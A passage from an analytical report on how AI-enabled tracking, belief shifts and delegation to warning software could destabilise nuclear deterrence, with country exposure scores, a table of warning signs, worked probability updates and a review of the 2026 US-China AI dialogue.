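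Russia would also have to consider the British and French nuclear forces together. In July 2025 the two countries declared that they could coordinate these forces, while each kept control of its own. If each has one submarine at sea and Russia has a 5% chance of destroying either one, its chance of destroying both is 0.25%. The benefit depends on Russia believing that one country would retaliate for an attack on the other.

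### Allies without nuclear weapons

Countries such as South Korea, Japan and Poland have no nuclear forces for an enemy to disarm. They depend on the survival of American weapons and on an American president's willingness to use them. AI could increase or decrease that willingness.

Suppose North Korea has ten missiles that can reach the United States. With four interceptors fired at each, every warhead has about a 4% chance of getting through, so the chance that at least one hits an American city is about 34%. If better tracking allowed American and South Korean forces to destroy 90% of the missiles before launch, that chance would fall to about 4%. An American promise to defend Seoul would then be easier to believe. But the same improvement would give Kim a strong reason to fire early or delegate the decision to launch. That could make North Korea more dangerous to Seoul, which would remain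 within range of weapons that American homeland defences can't stop.

North Korea is trying to make the American promise less credible. Han describes its long-range missiles as a means of "decoupling", or making the United States hesitate to defend South Korea, and recommends closer nuclear sharing between the two allies in response. American sensors are unlikely to make such a difference for European allies, because Russia's nuclear force is far too large for the United States to disarm. The credibility of the promise to them depends mainly on politics.

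An ally could also lose confidence in its protection without any change in military power. If China announced that AI could track American submarines, Japanese officials might doubt the American nuclear guarantee. Even if American admirals knew the claim was false, secrecy would limit what they could say. CNAS advises Washington to consult its allies closely about how AI will affect extended deterrence.

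### Scoring the relationships

The scores below run from 1 for low exposure to 3 for high, and apply to the first country or pair named in each row. They are judgements, and the evidence is much better for some countries than for others. The table leaves out allies because they have no nuclear force to score.

| Exposed side and rival | Hidden weapons | Time | Rival's lead | Command links | Mixed forces | Total |
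|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, against the United States and South Korea | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Pakistan, against India | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| China, against the United States | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Russia, against the United States | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Britain and France, against Russia | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 |

North Korea ranks first under any weighting, but the order of the others depends on the weighting. If the number of hidden weapons counts double, Britain and France overtake Russia by 11 points to 10. The criteria that matter most for a disarming strike are hidden weapons, the rival's lead and command links. If only these count, Pakistan, China, Britain and France tie on 6 points, and Russia has 5. Pakistan therefore ranks second because of its short decision times and mixed forces, which make a mistaken war more likely but don't make its arsenal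 easier to destroy.

The totals also leave out how many people a war would kill. If deterrence between Russia and the United States were one-tenth as likely to fail as deterrence in Korea, but failure killed 50 times as many people, the expected deaths would be five times as high. A government trying to reduce expected deaths might reasonably start with Russia and the United States.

The final table rates how exposed each relationship is to the three tipping points before about 2036. These ratings are also a judgement.

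| Relationship | Capability | Belief | Delegation | Main reasons | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean Peninsula | Medium | High | High | Small force, plans for pre-emption, and a law that orders automatic retaliation | High on belief, low on how launch orders would work |
| India and Pakistan | Low | Medium | Medium | Very short flight times and strikes near nuclear headquarters, but restrained nuclear signalling in 2025 | Medium |
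| China and the United States | Low | High | Medium | China is already adding weapons and raising readiness, and an American attack on its conventional missiles could look like a nuclear first strike | Medium, since China's motives are unclear |
| Russia and the United States | Low | Medium | Medium | Large and varied forces, offset by Russia's lag in AI and its history of automation | Medium |
| Britain and France, with Russia | Low | Low | Low | Few boats at sea, but they are hard to find and need not fire quickly | Medium to 2036, low after 2050 |
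| Allies under extended deterrence | Same as the guarantor's | Medium | Same as the guarantor's | Allies can lose faith in the promise while the guarantor's weapons remain safe | Low, because it depends on individual leaders |

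## What signs would show a tipping point approaching

To use a sign, analysts need to know its normal level, who can see it change and how large a change should worry them. A British missile submarine leaving port is normal, for example, because Britain usually keeps one at sea. If China sent most of its submarines out in the same week, other governments would want to know why.

The table lists eleven signs. A name in the last column means the person or organisation has warned about the development or predicted it as a reaction. For example, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, argues that AI able to track other countries' nuclear forces could set off an arms race. Signs marked "inference" follow from how the weapons and warning systems work. All the alarm levels are judgements.

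| Sign and what it measures | Who could observe it | Alarming reading | Reading in late 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability:** satellite tracking of vehicles (how continuously an attacker can follow launchers) | The satellites' owner; outsiders can count satellites but can't judge the software | Gaps of five minutes or less over a rival's launch areas | Hundreds of small American spy satellites in orbit, with secret revisit times | Federation of American Scientists |
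| **Capability:** submarine tracking (whether a navy can stay with a quiet boat) | The hunting navy, and sometimes the hunted one | A navy follows several boats for weeks in the open ocean | No known public demonstration | Federation of American Scientists |
| **Capability:** interceptors (how many retaliating missiles a state could stop) | Anyone who tracks launches and satellites | Several thousand in orbit | 44 American ground-based interceptors; a large orbital force is still only planned | Pimpale |
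| **Belief:** peacetime alert (how many weapons are ready to fire) | Rival intelligence agencies, analysts with commercial images | China loads most of its warheads onto missiles | About 4,012 warheads deployed worldwide in January, perhaps 34 of them Chinese | Inference |
| **Belief:** launch on warning (whether a state plans to fire before warheads land) | Rival agencies; outsiders can study doctrine, exercises and warning satellites | China practises it with large numbers of loaded silos | China is launching warning satellites and preparing some silo missiles for rapid launch | Pimpale, Horowitz |
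| **Belief:** launch authority passed down in advance (who can fire if the leader is silent) | Mostly insiders, though some states publish laws | Field commanders hold the authority in peacetime | North Korea's constitution lets Kim delegate a counterstrike | Horowitz |
| **Belief:** warhead growth (how many weapons a state thinks it needs) | SIPRI, the Pentagon and other estimators | China adds over 100 a year for several years, or the United States and Russia load their reserves | China added about 20 in 2025 | Pimpale |
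| **Belief:** submarine patrols (how safe a navy thinks its boats are) | Rival navies, analysts with images of ports | A navy suddenly sends most of its boats out, or pulls them back to defended waters | British and French boats use the open ocean; Russian and Chinese ones mostly stay near home | Inference |
| **Delegation:** AI in attack assessment (how far software judges a warning) | Insiders; outsiders can read budgets and testimony | Software counts as one of the confirmations that an attack is real | Simple AI already works in some American early-warning sensors | Mishra and Reiner |
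| **Delegation:** time for human review | Insiders only | Officers confirm a warning without time to check it | Secret | Kimball |
| **Delegation:** removal of independent sensors or watch staff | Insiders; legislators can see budgets and staffing | A government closes a radar or cuts a shift because software replaces it | Secret | Horowitz for staff, inference for sensors |

*Trump, Xi, Putin Hold First Nuclear Summit Amid Global Tensions*, an article from the American membership organisation AMAC, cites SIPRI's estimate of 4,012 deployed warheads. The estimate is a baseline for later years but does not show whether alert levels are rising.

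The five-minute threshold for gaps in satellite coverage is based on how far a mobile launcher can drive. At 40 km/h, a launcher unseen for five minutes could be anywhere within an area of only about 35 square kilometres. Gaps that short would be much more alarming if the same state had also tested long-range missiles that can be redirected in flight.

The system in the earlier example required about 8,000 interceptors in orbit. Rivals would see the launches long before it was complete, though the warning might still be shorter than they wanted. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that SpaceX alone already had more than 8,000 satellites in orbit, whereas governments operated fewer than 500 in the 1990s.

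### Why fear may show before capability

Leaders can react to a weapon that nobody has built yet, especially if their countermeasures, such as new silos, take years to build. Signs that leaders believe in the threat would then appear long before any sign that the weapon is possible, and the latter might never appear.

They are also easier to see than progress in tracking, which may be invisible from outside. Silos require large construction sites, submarines have to leave port, and a government that wants its threats believed may publish its launch rules, as North Korea did.

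Commercial data could make changes in alert levels even more visible. Shaw and colleagues, who interviewed 32 experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, use the term "digital exhaust" for the traces that people's phones and other devices leave. They worry that an enemy could use these traces to find and target the people who run nuclear forces. The same traces might also show an outside analyst that a missile base had cancelled leave.

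It is easier to see that a country has changed how it operates its nuclear forces than to know why. The Soviet Union may have moved its missile submarines to the bastions because it feared American tracking, or simply because its new missiles had a longer range. The reasons for China's preparations for rapid launch today are just as unclear.

Delegation is the hardest of the three to observe. The Federation of American Scientists' memo describes a shift from a human "in the loop" to a human "on the loop", who only watches the machine make the decision. This shift may not be visible from outside, since the same officers may sit in the same room.

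Planting errors in exercises would measure this shift better than counting how often officers overrule the software, because they would have little reason to overrule a system that was nearly always right. If a warning centre inserted 20 false alarms into its exercises each year, and officers caught 18 of them at first but only 10 three years later, human control would have weakened even if the written procedures were the same. The memo recommends testing AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, which would make such an exercise more realistic. A government could give the results to legislators in private, but rivals would probably never see them.

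### How much one sign should change an estimate

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a belief tipping point is near. Suppose also that governments raise alert levels 80% of the time when one is near and 30% of the time when none is, because they also do so for exercises, elections or ordinary quarrels.

Suppose a tipping point is near in 100 of 1,000 situations like the present one. The sign appears in 80 of those 100 and in 270 of the other 900. A tipping point is therefore near in 80 of the 350 situations with the sign, so an analyst who sees the sign should raise the estimated probability that one is near from 10% to about 23%.

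| What the analyst sees | Situations with a tipping point near | Situations without one | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One sign | 80 | 270 | 23% |
| Two independent signs | 64 | 81 | 44% |
| Two signs that partly share a cause | 72 | 189 | 28% |
| Two signs that always appear together | 80 | 270 | 23% |
| The sign fails to appear | 20 | 630 | 3% |

Two signs are much stronger evidence if they are independent than if they share a cause. If China put its launchers on higher alert and sent more submarines to sea, an analyst might count two signs and raise the estimate to 44%. But a crisis over Taiwan could cause both, whatever China thought about the safety of its arsenal. In the row for a partly shared cause, once one sign has appeared, the other follows 90% of the time if a tipping point is near and 70% of the time if it isn't, so the second sign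 adds only five percentage points. If the two always appeared together, the second would add nothing.

Reports can share a cause too. Ten newspaper articles that all rely on the same intelligence leak are one piece of evidence.

Watching many signs also makes false alarms more likely. If each of the eleven signs in the table had an independent 30% chance of appearing in a given year for reasons unrelated to a tipping point, at least one would appear in 98% of years. Analysts who decide only afterwards which sign mattered will nearly always find one. They should write down in advance which readings would change their minds, and in which direction.

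### Secrecy and bluff

The example assumes that governments neither hide signs nor fake them, which is unrealistic for signs of capability. A navy that could track its rival's submarines would keep this secret, because the rival would otherwise change its patrols. A navy might also fake this ability to make its rival worry.

Suppose that states with a real tracking capability reveal it 20% of the time, while states without one claim or appear to have it 30% of the time. If we initially put the chance that a state has the capability at 10%, a public demonstration would lower that estimate to 7%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an announcement such as the Chinese claim of a 5% escape chance deserves little weight without details of the test.

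Governments distort belief signs in other ways. A state may raise its alert level to show resolve in a dispute even if it considers its arsenal safe. A frightened state may hide its fear, since admitting that its weapons are vulnerable would invite pressure from its rival. But belief signs are harder to fake for long. Keeping extra submarines at sea wears out boats and crews, so a navy that does it for a year probably has a serious reason.

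### Signs of restraint

Some developments should lower the estimated probability that a tipping point is near. Suppose the analyst has seen one warning sign and puts that probability at 23%, and the United States and Russia then resume exchanging data on their forces. If governments do this 20% of the time when a tipping point is near and 50% of the time otherwise, the estimate falls back to 11%. Resuming the exchange mostly affects belief, and perhaps delegation, rather than capability.

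The signs available in late 2026 are weak. With the data exchanges and legal limits gone, launch notifications are the main safeguard left to watch. Most of these are now routine, so the main warning would be one of the three countries no longer giving them, which should worry the others.

The declaration that the United States, Russia and China issued in Shenzhen added little. Kimball points out in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the same three countries, with Britain and France, had already affirmed in 2022 that a nuclear war cannot be won. The five have also held formal nuclear talks since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. Governments evidently sign such statements in good years and bad, so another one should hardly change an estimate of how close a tipping point is.

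A more hopeful opinion article, Eurasia Review's *Shenzhen Gave The Arms Race Its First Brake Since New START*, argues that just getting China to the table was progress. It proposes watching whether the G20 summit in Miami in December names negotiators, which anyone can check. Two other proposals would also be easy to recognise if governments adopted them. Kimball wants all five countries to freeze the size of their forces. According to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, Xi suggested a crisis-communication mechanism for the three largest powers.

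### The American and Chinese AI channel

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, 2026).

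The agreement came on 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. It provides for a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Neither quoted passage gives a date for opening the channel or mentions nuclear weapons.

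In November, Bessent said each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected the two countries to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. Later that month he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement included this.

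Much of the channel is still only planned. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, expected the next round to cover these questions, including which incidents to report, how quickly, and what to do if one side fails to report one.

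In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. He added that both governments would first need rules requiring their companies to report such incidents to them. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

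The dialogue has met at least once, in September. United Daily News reported that the next round would take place on 27 November, but it is unclear whether it did. There is no sign that either side has used the channel.

This is a weak sign of restraint for nuclear deterrence. Finance and trade officials lead the dialogue, but military officers would have to respond to a false missile warning within minutes. The channel would be a stronger sign if the two governments agreed that it covered faults and intrusions in warning systems, staffed it around the clock and made regular test calls. During the same visit, the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), and that promise may matter more.

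### The signs most worth tracking

A good sign is hard to fake and has few innocent explanations. Warhead totals are unreliable signs because estimators revise them, the growth of China's arsenal has varied a great deal from year to year, and governments build weapons for many reasons. Public claims about AI that can find submarines are even less reliable.

Submarine patrols are probably the best sign of what a government believes about the safety of its nuclear forces. Analysts can count boats in port from commercial satellite images, a change in patrols is expensive to keep up, and a navy that moves its boats is acting on its own judgement of how safe they are. China's missile silos are the next best sign. Loaded missiles, a complete set of warning satellites and exercises in rapid launch would together show that China had adopted launch on warning, whatever its official policy.

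The number of interceptors in orbit is the easiest sign of capability to measure, because nobody can hide thousands of them. The count would not show that the interceptors worked or that anyone could find the submarines, but no government would build so many without expecting to stop a large number of missiles.

The best sign of how far officers have delegated judgment to AI is how many planted false alarms they catch, but only governments can track it. Legislators could ask for that figure every year, along with the number of people on watch and the number of sensors that don't feed the same software. A fall in all three would be worrying even if no rival had gained any ability to strike first.
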